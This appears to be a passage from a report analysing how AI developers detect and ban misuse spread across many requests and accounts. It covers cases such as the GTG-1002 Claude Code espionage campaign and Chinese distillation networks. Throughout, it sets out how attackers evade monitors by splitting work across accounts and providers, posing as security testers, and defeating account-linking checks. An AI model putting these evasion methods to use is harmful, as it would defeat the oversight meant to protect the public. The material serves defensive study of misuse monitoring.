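A filter that blocks single requests at 5 points would have let all seven through, but the account's total reaches the threshold on day 10. Attackers are rare to begin with, so the odds that this user is one are still lower than 1,024 to 1.

Adding scores is correct only if each request provides new evidence. A toxicologist who asks one unusual question will probably ask ten more on the same subject, and a monitor that counts each as a new reason for suspicion will flag her ordinary work. Brown and colleagues' buffer avoids this error, since a model reads the requests together and could recognise them as one line of work. But the buffer has a problem with heavy users, because the 30 most suspicious requests out of 400 will look worse than the 30 most suspicious out of 50, even if the user is harmless.

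### When the attacker divides the trace

Suppose the attacker in the hypothetical 60-day project earns one point a day on average. If he uses one account at a time, he reaches 10 points every ten days and loses six accounts and 18 days, as before.

If he spreads the same requests evenly over three accounts, each one takes 30 days to reach the threshold. He still loses six accounts, but in two batches of three. If he can replace a whole batch in 3 days, he loses 6 days instead of 18. With seven accounts, each ends the project with 8.6 points and the monitor never flags any of them. He still needs six extra accounts, but he can now obtain them while he works. The developer could lower the threshold to 8, but that would flag more harmless users, and he could evade it with an eighth account.

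If the developer recognises that the seven accounts belong to one person, it can add up their totals, and the flag comes on day 10 as before. Brown and colleagues' defence assumes an identifier that stays the same across sessions. They concede that a determined attacker could rotate accounts, but argue that this takes money and effort, that identity checks would increase both, and that the rotation may itself look abnormal. The networks of fraudulent accounts in the 2026 model-copying campaigns are a harder test of that argument than the benchmark is.

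Linking accounts within one provider does not help if the attacker uses several providers. An attacker with one account at each of three providers also takes 30 days to reach 10 points, and no provider can add up the totals unless they share user data. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, remove part of the trace. If the attacker in the table had asked such a model only the questions from days 7 and 10, his account would have had 4 points.

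How much an attacker still needs the monitored service depends on how good the unmonitored model is. Brown and colleagues repeated their biology test, giving the attacker stronger open-weight models. Qwen2.5-72B answered 68 percent of the questions alone and 78 percent with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B scored 73 percent with or without GPT-5, so an attacker using it would have had no reason to send OpenAI any requests. This result may overstate the open model's ability, because a Qwen3 model helped to select the questions. Llama 3.1 405B, which refused more of the questions, rose from 34 to 71 percent with GPT-5's help.

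Detecting spread-out misuse in time therefore depends on the attacker leaving a recognisable trace, in one place, early enough for a response to matter. The benchmark tests whether a monitor can recognise the trace when it is all in one place, but not how early the monitor does so. Brown and colleagues count a defence as successful if it flags the attacker before he completes a harmful task, but their experiment classifies histories of up to 400 requests, and they do not report how many answers the attacker has by then. An attacker may also do the innocent background work first and ask the revealing questions last, so that even a perfect monitor would flag him late.

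### OpenAI's monitoring from 2025 to 2026

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse and act on websites. In the accompanying safety report, called a system card, OpenAI wrote that if harmful biological help got past its filters, it would detect this and respond before the misuse led to severe harm. It expected an attacker to need the model for "weeks or months".

The monitoring had two stages. A fast classifier looked for conversations about biology and found 96.0 percent of them. A slower reasoning model then judged whether the content was dangerous. On deliberately difficult examples, it caught 83.8 percent of the dangerous content, and 64.7 percent of its flags were correct. Automated systems and biological-threat experts also looked for users to ban, and OpenAI said it had measures against people who came back after a ban or used several accounts.

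To test enforcement, OpenAI sent two days of its red team's traffic through the process. Every active tester was queued for high-risk review, and staff banned them all. Because the testers were trying to extract dangerous answers, this is weak evidence that the process would catch someone who avoids dangerous-looking questions for two months. OpenAI acknowledged that users might combine harmless information from separate sessions. It considered the risk low because novices had gained little from ChatGPT Agent in one-hour quizzes on two biological agents. They averaged 50.5 percent with it and 44.7 percent without it on one quiz, and 36.9 percent with it and 37.8 percent without it on the other. An hour is far too short to show what someone could assemble over weeks, and the quizzes did not test whether a monitor would notice someone doing so.

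A year later, OpenAI reported that for GPT-5.6 the two stages together had a recall of 94.8 percent in biology and 80.6 percent in cybersecurity. The test examples included borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from the company's investigators and synthetic conversations. These figures are not comparable with those of 2025, which measured each stage separately on different examples. More importantly, the GPT-5.6 figures measure the share of examples detected among those that experts consider high-risk. A monitor could detect all of those and still miss a project made up of requests that are each permissible.

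The July 2026 card does describe a process aimed at users. Accounts that cross a risk threshold get deeper automated review and sometimes go to a human reviewer, who may consider a pattern of escalation as well as single violations. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, restrict what the model will do for it, ask the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" because defenders and attackers often do the same things.

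By September 2026, OpenAI had moved from treating divided requests as a remaining risk to making them a central assumption. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) assumes that a user can combine permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools", and it assesses cyber risk at the level of whole operations. For accounts it considers high-risk, OpenAI made the model refuse more and gave the monitors more context to read. This comes closer to Brown and colleagues' buffer, but only for users who have already aroused suspicion. In describing its enforcement for GPT-5.6 and Astra, OpenAI does not report what share of abusive accounts it catches or how long that takes, the two figures most needed to support a claim of timely detection.

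### Conversations the developer cannot read

Under what OpenAI calls Zero Data Retention, it doesn't store some business customers' prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the existing safety checks for these customers judge each interaction separately, although some serious risks appear only across several interactions or accounts. In the worked example, this would mean resetting the total to zero after every request.

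Anthropic's first answer was to require businesses that used Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, to let it store their conversations for 30 days. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* contrasts this requirement with OpenAI's promise of zero retention. Thirty days would cover only half of the invented project, although a developer could delete the text and keep the running score. Anthropic has since decided to soften the rule through a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which companies with zero-retention policies are to keep the data themselves, on their own servers or with particular cloud providers. While it prepared the programme, Anthropic let eligible companies use the model with no retention. OpenAI announced its own system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. Automated software looks for patterns across conversations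 that stay on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer holds. OpenAI receives only a narrow signal, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) also reports that the prompts and answers stay hidden.

This would restore some of the lost history, but OpenAI's staff cannot read the flagged conversations unless the customer chooses to share them. Without that access, a reviewer trying to tell an attacker from a security researcher would have to rely on a category and a severity level. The arrangement also works better for an honest company with one dishonest employee than for a dishonest company, which would control the stored evidence. The announcement does not explain what would stop such a company from altering or deleting it. In its developer documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to make particular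 models ineligible for zero retention.

Even with full logs, a developer may be unable to separate one person's requests from another's, sometimes for technical reasons. For example, some requests through OpenAI's API carry no lasting conversation identifier, so its monitor for models that act against their users' wishes checks each request but cannot link them into a sequence.

Resale creates a similar problem by putting many people behind one account. If a company builds an app on a developer's model, or a cloud platform sells access to it, thousands of people may reach the model through a single customer's account. Their scores would add up to an alarming total even if none of them had done anything wrong, and a real attacker would be hard to distinguish from the other users. Banning the account would cut off everyone. OpenAI therefore lets such customers attach a safety identifier to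 each end user's requests, so that it can restrict one person instead of the whole app. The customer assigns these identifiers, and if it gives a new one to anyone who signs up with a new email address, an attacker can reset their total to zero by signing up again.

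## The 2025 AI-run espionage campaign and the harm done before a ban

Anthropic has disclosed enough about one spying campaign to roughly date its detection and the bans that followed. The main source is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). The company attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

The group built a framework around Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs as well as write them. A human operator entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, for separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the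 tactical work, while people approved the main steps, such as using stolen passwords or choosing which data to take.

These attackers had the guarded model carry out the attack, while those in Brown and colleagues' benchmark only asked questions. That made each attack fast. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found a weakness, wrote code to exploit it, got in and explored the internal network in 1 to 4 hours, with 2 to 10 minutes of human work. In another, it spent 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting a database and creating a hidden account for later access. Between these two stages, Claude had to collect passwords and move through the network, and Anthropic doesn't say how long that took. If it took a few hours, a whole intrusion could be finished in one or two working days.

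### What Anthropic has disclosed about the dates

| Event | What Anthropic has disclosed |
|---|---|
| First harmful use | No date |
| First confirmed attack | Within two weeks before detection |
| Detection | Mid-September 2025 |
| Investigation | The following ten days |
| Bans | During those ten days, as staff identified each account |
| Organisations targeted | Roughly 30 |
| Organisations breached | "A handful" |

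The two-week figure comes from the written testimony of Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, at a congressional hearing in December 2025, not from the November report. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) contains his statement that the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' "first confirmed offensive activity". The two weeks are therefore counted from the earliest attack that investigators could confirm. The group used many accounts and a network that hid where its traffic came from, so it may have run trials or earlier attacks that nobody has linked to it.

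If the last ban came at the end of the ten days, the group still had some access up to 24 days after its first confirmed attack. Anthropic does not say how many accounts it banned, when it banned the first or the last, or how many of the breaches came after detection. Without that last figure, outsiders cannot tell how much harm the group did in those ten days. If every breach had already happened by mid-September, banning the accounts immediately on detection would have prevented none of them.

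At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken about two weeks. Graham cited the hidden network, the harmless-looking tasks and the false story about security testing. He told another member that automated monitoring had flagged the activity and that people had then investigated. According to Anthropic, the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, which suggests that enough evidence had to build up before monitoring could flag it.

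### What outsiders could not check

Several security specialists objected that Anthropic had published too little evidence. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the researcher Kevin Beaumont complains that the report contains no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders recognise the same attacker. He adds that the attackers used only standard techniques that defenders can already detect. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* also criticises the lack of these traces. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

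Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign. But she said that outsiders still could not tell which tasks the AI had accelerated and which the attackers could have done with ordinary tools. If the attackers would have achieved the same breaches with ordinary tools, banning their accounts sooner would have prevented less harm than the number of breaches suggests.

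Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared the indicators privately with firms and laboratories that have information-sharing agreements with it. This answers the complaint that defenders got nothing, but only for those partners, and it doesn't let anyone else check the timeline. If the indicators were published, any organisation could search its own logs for the group's first visit and independently date the start of the campaign. For now, every date comes from Anthropic, which benefits if its detection looks fast, although Graham did testify under oath.

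Press coverage has also made the scale of the harm less clear. CyberScoop's article opens by claiming that the group breached at least 30 organisations, whereas Anthropic reports about 30 targets and only a handful of successful intrusions.

### Harm that builds up and harm that comes at the end

How much a faster response would have helped depends on when the harm occurs. Some harm builds up steadily while the attacker has access. If it grows by *r* each day, the total over a response window of *R* days is *r* × *R*, and halving the window halves the damage. Other harm occurs only when the attacker finishes a project that takes *H* days, so stopping the attacker prevents all of it if the project is still unfinished and none of it otherwise.

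Suppose the developer is equally likely to catch an active attacker on any day, and takes 10 days on average. The chance that the attacker is still undetected after *t* days is then exp(−*t*/10). A 2-day project finishes undetected with probability exp(−0.2), or 0.82. The invented 60-day project does so with probability exp(−6), or 0.0025, about 1 in 400.

The next table compares this with a developer that takes 5 days on average. The first row gives the expected damage from an operation that does one unit of harm a day until it is caught. The other rows give the chance that a project finishes.

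| Kind of harm | Mean delay of 10 days | Mean delay of 5 days | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady harm | 10 units | 5 units | 50% |
| 2-day project | 0.82 | 0.67 | 18% |
| 10-day project | 0.37 | 0.14 | 63% |
| 60-day project | 0.0025 | 0.000006 | 99.8% |

Halving the mean delay squares the chance of finishing, which lowers 0.82 to about 0.67 and 0.0025 to about 0.000006. Doubling the speed of detection therefore achieves least, proportionally, against the fast projects that the example safety case also left unsolved. The figures for the 60-day project assume that a ban ends it, but an attacker who returns on a replacement account, as the operators of the 2026 model-copying campaigns did, can resume the project.

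GTG-1002 combined both patterns. Each intrusion gave the attackers what they wanted only near its end, but the campaign consisted of many short intrusions, so its harm built up over time. If the group had attacked one organisation at a time, taking 2 days for each, it would have finished an average of 4.5 intrusions before detection with a mean delay of 10 days, and 2.0 with a mean delay of 5 days. Faster detection would have protected the organisations the group had not yet reached, though seldom the one it was attacking at the time.

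The group attacked several targets at once. If it had started five 2-day intrusions together, there would have been an 82 percent chance that all five finished undetected, assuming the extra activity did not attract attention. It probably would have, since at its peak the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. If five times the activity made detection five times as likely each day, the chance would fall to 37 percent.

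The bans also did not end the harm to organisations that the group had already breached. Anthropic found evidence that the group passed its access on to other teams, who would not have needed Claude to use it. Such harm continues until the victim finds the intruders and shuts them out. If that happens 60 days after a ban on day 24, the intruders have 84 days in all. Halving the time to the ban would reduce this to 72 days, only 14 percent less. Warning the victim early could reduce it much more. Anthropic says that it notified affected organisations "as appropriate" during its ten-day investigation, but does not say how long after each breach the warning came.

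### Why the chance of detection may change

Assuming a constant daily chance of detection simplifies the arithmetic by treating all attackers as equally careful. Suppose that nine attackers in ten are careless and last 4 days on average before detection, while the tenth is careful and lasts 64 days. The mean is still 10 days, but the share who could finish a 60-day project undetected is 3.9 percent, about 16 times as high as before, and nearly all of them are careful. A developer that knew only the mean would badly underestimate the danger from the people most likely to carry out a long project.

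Detection can also become more likely as evidence builds up. In the scoring example from the previous section, the monitor flagged an account when its total reached 10 points, on day 10. Under that rule, an attacker can always finish a 2-day project but can finish a 60-day project only by splitting the work between accounts. Anthropic's remark about the sustained nature of the attack fits this pattern better than it fits a constant rate of detection.

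Detection also doesn't stop an attacker until someone acts on it. If investigators always wait 10 days after detection to ban an attacker, the attacker can finish any project shorter than 10 days. The delay also raises the chance of finishing a 60-day project from exp(−6) to exp(−5), or from 0.25 to 0.67 percent.

### Banning at once or investigating first

Investigators may have good reason to delay a ban. Banning an account immediately alerts the operator and stops investigators from using the account to find the operator's others. But the operator continues to do harm while they watch.

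Suppose an operator has ten accounts, each doing one unit of harm a day, and the developer has found one of them. If the developer bans that account at once and investigates no further, the other nine stay active for another 10 days on average and do 90 units of harm. If it leaves all ten open until it has found the whole network, it allows 10 units of harm for each day of waiting. Waiting therefore allows less harm only if the investigation takes less than 9 days. With two accounts instead of ten, it would have to take less than 5 days.

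Anthropic took a middle course by banning accounts as it identified them. If investigators find one of the ten accounts each day and close it that evening, the accounts do 55 units of harm, compared with 100 if the investigators wait until the tenth day to close them all. But the first ban may warn the operator, who can then change his methods or move his work to an account that nobody has found. A developer could also leave an account open but restrict what the model will do for it, as OpenAI does with some high-risk users, though the operator might notice that too.

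These calculations apply to harm that accumulates over time. If the operator is about to finish a project, delaying a ban by even one day may allow all the damage. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people had to approve the theft of data, and an investigator who expected such a request would have had a strong reason to ban the account immediately.

A case from August 2026 suggests that investigators can gain from seeing the whole network. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. Paganini (2026) explains in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* that the operators gave the institute enough content to look legitimate and used social media to draw people to it. Banning one account for misleading posts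 might have stopped some of the advertising without exposing the institute.

### Almost 100 articles under false names

OpenAI reported another slow-moving operation on 8 October 2026. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, Iranian operators used ChatGPT to refine articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write emails offering them to editors. The articles carried the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found that about a dozen outlets had published or syndicated almost 100 of them between July 2025 and October 2026.

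That is six or seven articles a month. No single article completed the project, so a ban at any point would have prevented some harm. If the pace had been steady, a ban halfway through would have halved the number of articles. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the articles became more frequent after the war between the two countries began in 2026. If the operators placed, for example, 3 a month for ten months and then 14 a month for five, a ban halfway through the 15 months would have prevented more than three-quarters of them.

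The 15 months run from the first article to the last, so they may not be the time OpenAI took to respond. Neither CNA nor The Straits Times reports when the operators first used ChatGPT or when OpenAI first suspected them. The operators may have started with another company's model. OpenAI warns in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that such groups may use different models at different points in their work. If these operators did, OpenAI saw only part of the operation and could cut off only that part.

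It is also unclear how many of the articles depended on ChatGPT. Fakti.bg's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda* reports that the operators supplied drafts in English and had the model adapt them to particular editors' requirements, so they could have kept writing after a ban, though perhaps with less success. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, argues in KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that AI made the language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thinks an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. Articles can also stay online after a ban. One fake author's posts on the American site Daily Kos were still up when the site answered reporters' questions about them.

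A ban removed even less of the Russian operation that OpenAI exposed on the same day. The operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, so losing it would have slowed their reporting but left the centre and its staff in place. OpenAI did more damage by exposing the operation, drawing much of its evidence from the operators' own reports. But those reports are a poor measure of the harm, because the operators also claimed credit for events they had not caused.

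### Why caught cases cannot give the average delay

The public knows about these operations because a company caught them. If a developer averaged the time from first use to detection across many such cases and put the result into the risk model, the average would leave out everyone who finished and left before the developer noticed.

Suppose many attackers each carry out a 2-day project against one of two developers, and neither developer ever discovers an attacker who has already left. The first developer would take 10 days on average to detect an attacker who never left. It catches 18 percent of its attackers, after they have been active for an average of 23 hours. The second would take 100 days on average, and it catches only 2 percent, after an average of 24 hours. Judged by the attackers they catch, the developers look almost equally fast, although the first misses 82 percent of its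 attackers and the second misses 98 percent.

The records look alike because every delay in them is shorter than two days. Anyone who would have taken longer to catch has gone. For a true mean delay of *m* days and a project of *H* days, the average delay among caught attackers is

*m* − *H* / (exp(*H*/*m*) − 1)

When *m* is much larger than *H*, this is about half of *H*, however slow the developer is. Collecting more cases does not help, because a larger sample leaves out the same people. Old logs might reveal attackers after they had left, but only if the developer kept the logs and could recognise the misuse in them.

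Companies' choice of which cases to publish may push the average delay before a ban the other way. A state-sponsored campaign attracts more interest than an amateur banned after an hour, and an operation that lasts for months has more time to do something worth reporting. Published cases could therefore overstate the typical delay among caught users, even though the absence of undetected cases understates the delay for all misuse. Nobody can correct for both effects without knowing how many cases are missing.

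Groups that let themselves be seen may also differ from those that stay hidden. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would have made more sense for a Chinese state group to build its own system than to use Claude, and she suspects that GTG-1002 wanted publicity. That is speculation, and the group's efforts to hide its traffic are evidence against it. But if she is right, the two weeks are weak evidence about groups that want to stay hidden. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic could detect the campaign because the attackers used an American model, and warned that it would not see attacks run on Chinese ones.

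A developer can get better evidence by staging misuse itself, so that it knows when each case began. It could hire testers to imitate a patient attacker for two months without telling the monitoring staff, then record how many testers went undetected and how long it took to catch the rest. The result would depend on how well the testers imitated real attackers, but it would include the cases that monitoring missed.

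A developer can also check its detection against cases reported by victims or the police. If they reported 20 intrusions in which the attacker had used the developer's model, and the developer had already flagged 5 of them, it would be missing about three-quarters of the intrusions that other people notice. This estimate would not include intrusions that nobody notices.

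## Fraudulent accounts that replaced banned ones in the 2026 model-copying campaigns

An attacker with a 60-day project will very likely lose an account along the way, but the ban protects nobody if he can continue with another. Some of the most detailed public evidence on this concerns distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of secretly distilling Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the companies got access through resellers who ran large networks of fraudulent accounts.

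A company that copies a rival's model may not intend to hurt anyone, but Anthropic warns that the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The campaigns are relevant here because users kept returning after Anthropic banned many of their accounts.

### What the 24,000 accounts can show

Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Fortune (2026) and other outlets repeat the company's figures. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had publicly responded by publication. According to PC Gamer, the Chinese embassy called a later White House claim about such campaigns "pure slander", but it was replying to the American government, not to Anthropic's evidence.

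Other American sources make similar accusations. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports. The agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, since at least late 2024 (Caixin Global, 2026). The advisory supports the claim that the campaigns took place more than it supports Anthropic's count of accounts, though the agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' records.

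The count of 24,000 fraudulent accounts doesn't measure how often banned users returned. A single proxy network, which relays requests to hide where they come from, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time, so many of the 24,000 may not have been replacements for banned ones. Anthropic writes that a new account replaces each one it bans, but it doesn't say in its February post how many it banned, how long the replacements took or what they cost.

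The company's September threat report has better evidence that banned operators return. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, and the operators quickly moved their traffic to another pool. In May 2026 it also banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from regions Anthropic does not serve. The platform's operator returned within days and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

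All three companies accused in February appear again in September:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Activity reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million exchanges from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | A proxy service run through a shell company |

The numbers in the two columns are not directly comparable. Anthropic gives no period for the February totals, and it may have become better at recognising this traffic. DeepSeek and Moonshot had also begun passing their own customers' requests to Claude, which would raise the later figures. Even so, the February disclosure and the bans did not stop the companies. American developers had tightened access in response to earlier copying by DeepSeek, but a House committee found that this did not stop it either.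 ASIS International reports that Chinese users kept their access through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad.

### How a service recognises someone it has banned

A service can block a banned person's account immediately, but it has to compare that account's details with those of a new account to infer that both belong to the same person.

| Signal | What the service compares | How a returning user avoids a match | What that costs him |
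|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Card and billing details | Virtual or stolen cards | A new card for each account |
| Network | Internet addresses | Connections that pass through other people's homes | A continuing fee to a proxy service |
| Device | Features of the browser and computer | Software that imitates a different device | Little, once he has set it up |
| Phone | The number that receives a code | Foreign or borrowed numbers | A new number for each account |
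| Identity | Documents or a face | Another person's identity | A real person's cooperation, or a theft |
| Behaviour | Wording, timing and subject of requests | A different way of working | Changes to the project itself |

The operators of Alibaba's first pool of accounts used virtual cards, disposable email addresses and home internet connections, so they had a way around several of these checks. Iranian propaganda workers registered with foreign phone numbers and hid their location, but then repeatedly named their employers and cities in conversation with Claude.

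Criminals have also automated account creation on services outside AI. One Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's September report ran what the company calls a fraud account factory against exchanges and online marketplaces. Bots filled in the sign-up forms, commercial services solved the CAPTCHAs, and other software handled the emails and some of the identity verification. The group stored the verified accounts for later use. It also sent victims to a copy of a verification page, where they completed a genuine identity check and the group captured the verified session. Identity checks are harder to defeat than card checks, but this method gets through them without a forged document.

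Behaviour is harder to disguise in a large operation because copying a skill takes many similar requests. In Anthropic's example, a single prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts look like an attempt to copy that skill. DeepSeek's accounts showed identical patterns and coordinated timing, and some shared payment methods. Anthropic traced other accounts to Moonshot by matching data attached to the requests with the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans.

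Spreading the work over more accounts makes each one look more ordinary. At its peak, Alibaba's operation sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. A daily usage limit might have caught Alibaba's operation, but a limit low enough to catch Moonshot's would also have blocked many honest customers.

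### What a replacement account costs

Replacing a banned account takes money and time, and an attacker can often spend more of one to save the other. He may need 3 days to create an account himself but only an hour to start using one that someone else has prepared. He can also prepare spares while his current account still works. Anthropic linked a network of about a thousand fake accounts on X to a Turkish company. The network's operators ran each account for a while to make it look genuine before using it for propaganda. This preparation takes a long time, but it doesn't delay the switch to a new account after a ban.

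The hypothetical project would cost little unless accounts were very expensive. An attacker with $30,000, the limit that Clymer and colleagues set for a novice, could replace six accounts even if each cost almost $5,000. Price increases would cost large operations much more. If a developer's new checks added $100 to the price of each account, the lone attacker would pay $600 more in total, while a network replacing 20,000 accounts would pay $2 million more. These prices are invented, but the ratio between the two added costs would be the same for any price increase.

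Checks tied to a person work differently, because the attacker has only one identity of his own and needs six others. Anthropic says it can now require verification when its systems detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and that it bans accounts that fail. It has also strengthened verification for educational, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most often. These checks apply mainly to users who already look suspicious, so they will delay a returning attacker only if his new account looks suspicious too.

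Some attackers steal access instead of paying for it. Suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole a victim's API key, the secret code that lets a program use an account, and used it for further attacks for roughly three weeks. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing his requests with those of the rightful owners. Closing such an account cuts off an honest customer, and the attacker moves to another stolen key.

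### Whether progress survives a ban

Six bans cost the attacker in the invented project 6 hours or 18 days, depending on the replacement time, only if he resumes exactly where he stopped. Suppose instead that every ban destroys all his progress. He then needs one account that survives for 60 days, and if bans arrive at random at a constant rate, only about 1 account in 400 lasts that long. For a project of *H* days and an average of *m* days of use before a ban, the expected number of bans before he succeeds is

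exp(*H*/*m*) − 1

and the expected number of days of use is *m* times that. With *H* = 60 and *m* = 10, he would lose 402 accounts on average and need 4,024 days of use, which is about 11 years.

Real projects fall between these extremes. If the attacker can save his work at the end of each stage, he loses only his work on the unfinished stage when he is banned, and the same formula applies to each stage separately.

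| What survives a ban | Expected bans | Total time, 1 hour per account | Total time, 3 days per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 6 | 60.25 days | 78 days |
| Each finished day's work | 6.3 | 63 days | 82 days |
| Each finished 10-day stage | 10.3 | 104 days | 134 days |
| Each finished 30-day half | 38 | 383 days | 496 days |
| Nothing | 402 | 11 years | 14 years |

Raising the replacement time from an hour to 3 days makes the project 29 percent longer if all of the attacker's work survives a ban. If none of it survives, the project takes about 67 times as long as when all of it does, with either replacement time. An attacker who saves his work once a day finishes almost as fast as one who loses nothing. A developer assessing whether its bans matter should therefore first ask what the attacker loses, and only then how long a new account takes.

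Distillation is an extreme case, because every answer is useful as soon as the company saves it. Banning an account that has already supplied 10,000 answers removes none of them. SenseTime, another Chinese company in Anthropic's September report, used transcripts bought from data vendors, so it could collect Claude's answers without holding the accounts that produced them.

Users kept their progress in several other cases. A Chinese-speaking hacking group saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, so each new session could continue the campaign. Anthropic describes this as a way of working and doesn't say the group used it to recover from a ban, but the same files would serve that purpose. The virologists' research kept advancing after the ban on their platform, and Claude helped edit the results.

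A banned attacker loses any conversations he never copied, files stored only on the developer's servers, and any special access the account had earned. Losing special access could matter a great deal. If a model gives detailed biological help only to vetted researchers, a banned user would need another vetted account to get that help.

### Banning a whole network at once

Linking accounts lets a developer remove an attacker's spare accounts along with the one it caught. Suppose the attacker in the invented project is banned six times and always keeps spares ready, so he loses only an hour when the developer misses them. If the developer finds his spares every time, he has to start again with new accounts and loses 3 days per ban, or 18 days in all. If it finds them three times, he loses 9 days and 3 hours.

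Alibaba's second pool shows that a developer can find thousands of accounts and still miss important ones. Anthropic says it now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious activity before acting, instead of banning accounts one at a time. This is difficult when several organisations share a reseller. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and the 20,000-account network in February mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests. A shared card or internet address may therefore identify the reseller but not the user.

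Accounts can also be linked across companies. OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about banned users who were returning to its platform, and Anthropic then found a Kenyan political operation on Claude. Without the tip, each company would have had to detect the operation on its own.

A ban also warns the attacker. Suppose he hides better after each one, and his first account lasts 10 days of use, his second 20 and his third 40. He is then banned on days 10 and 30 of use and finishes on day 60, before a third ban. If replacing an account takes 3 days, he loses 6 days instead of 18. He may learn even more from a mass ban, because he can compare the banned accounts with those that survived.

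At least one company learned from refusals in a similar way. According to Anthropic, the company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's internal reasoning. Most failed, and the company built a larger campaign on the techniques that worked.

A September advisory from American agencies recommends better detection across accounts and networks. MeriTalk reports that it also advises developers to alter their models' answers subtly when they detect malicious distillation. An attacker who doesn't know he has been detected has no reason to change accounts, as he would after a ban, and he may waste weeks on poor material. But a customer whom the developer wrongly suspects would also get worse answers, and would have no ban to appeal.

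Some evidence suggests that making a model less useful to copyists can work where bans fail. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up because the model's safeguards degraded its attacks. Zhipu then continued its campaign with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's model, which its employees thought had weaker safeguards.

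### From a well-funded company to one person

A company that copies a model needs a huge number of answers, which helps to expose it. A lone attacker needs far fewer. A bird flu researcher in Anthropic's September report exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, which might be enough for a project like the invented one. Someone who works at that pace through one account at a time produces no synchronised traffic and no payment card shared by hundreds of accounts. If he returns after a ban, the developer has little to compare. If one user in 10,000 resembles him in subject and style, and the service has 10 million users, about 1,000 people match, nearly all of them innocent. A developer's success in linking thousands of accounts is therefore poor evidence that it would recognise one returning person.

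A lone attacker also lacks the companies' money and staff, but may need less of both than their example suggests. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce false political news. The French-speaking activist also worked alone. Anthropic found these people because they were persistent enough to attract an investigation, so their cases are no guide to how many banned amateurs gave up.

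An individual can also pay someone else to handle the bans. One reseller in the September report served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom drafted an entire grant application for research on poxviruses in about an hour. If a reseller loses an account, it can move its customers to another, perhaps without their noticing. The replacement time would then be close to zero, even for a customer with no technical skill and only one subscription. A developer that tests how long its own staff take to open a new account would miss this route.

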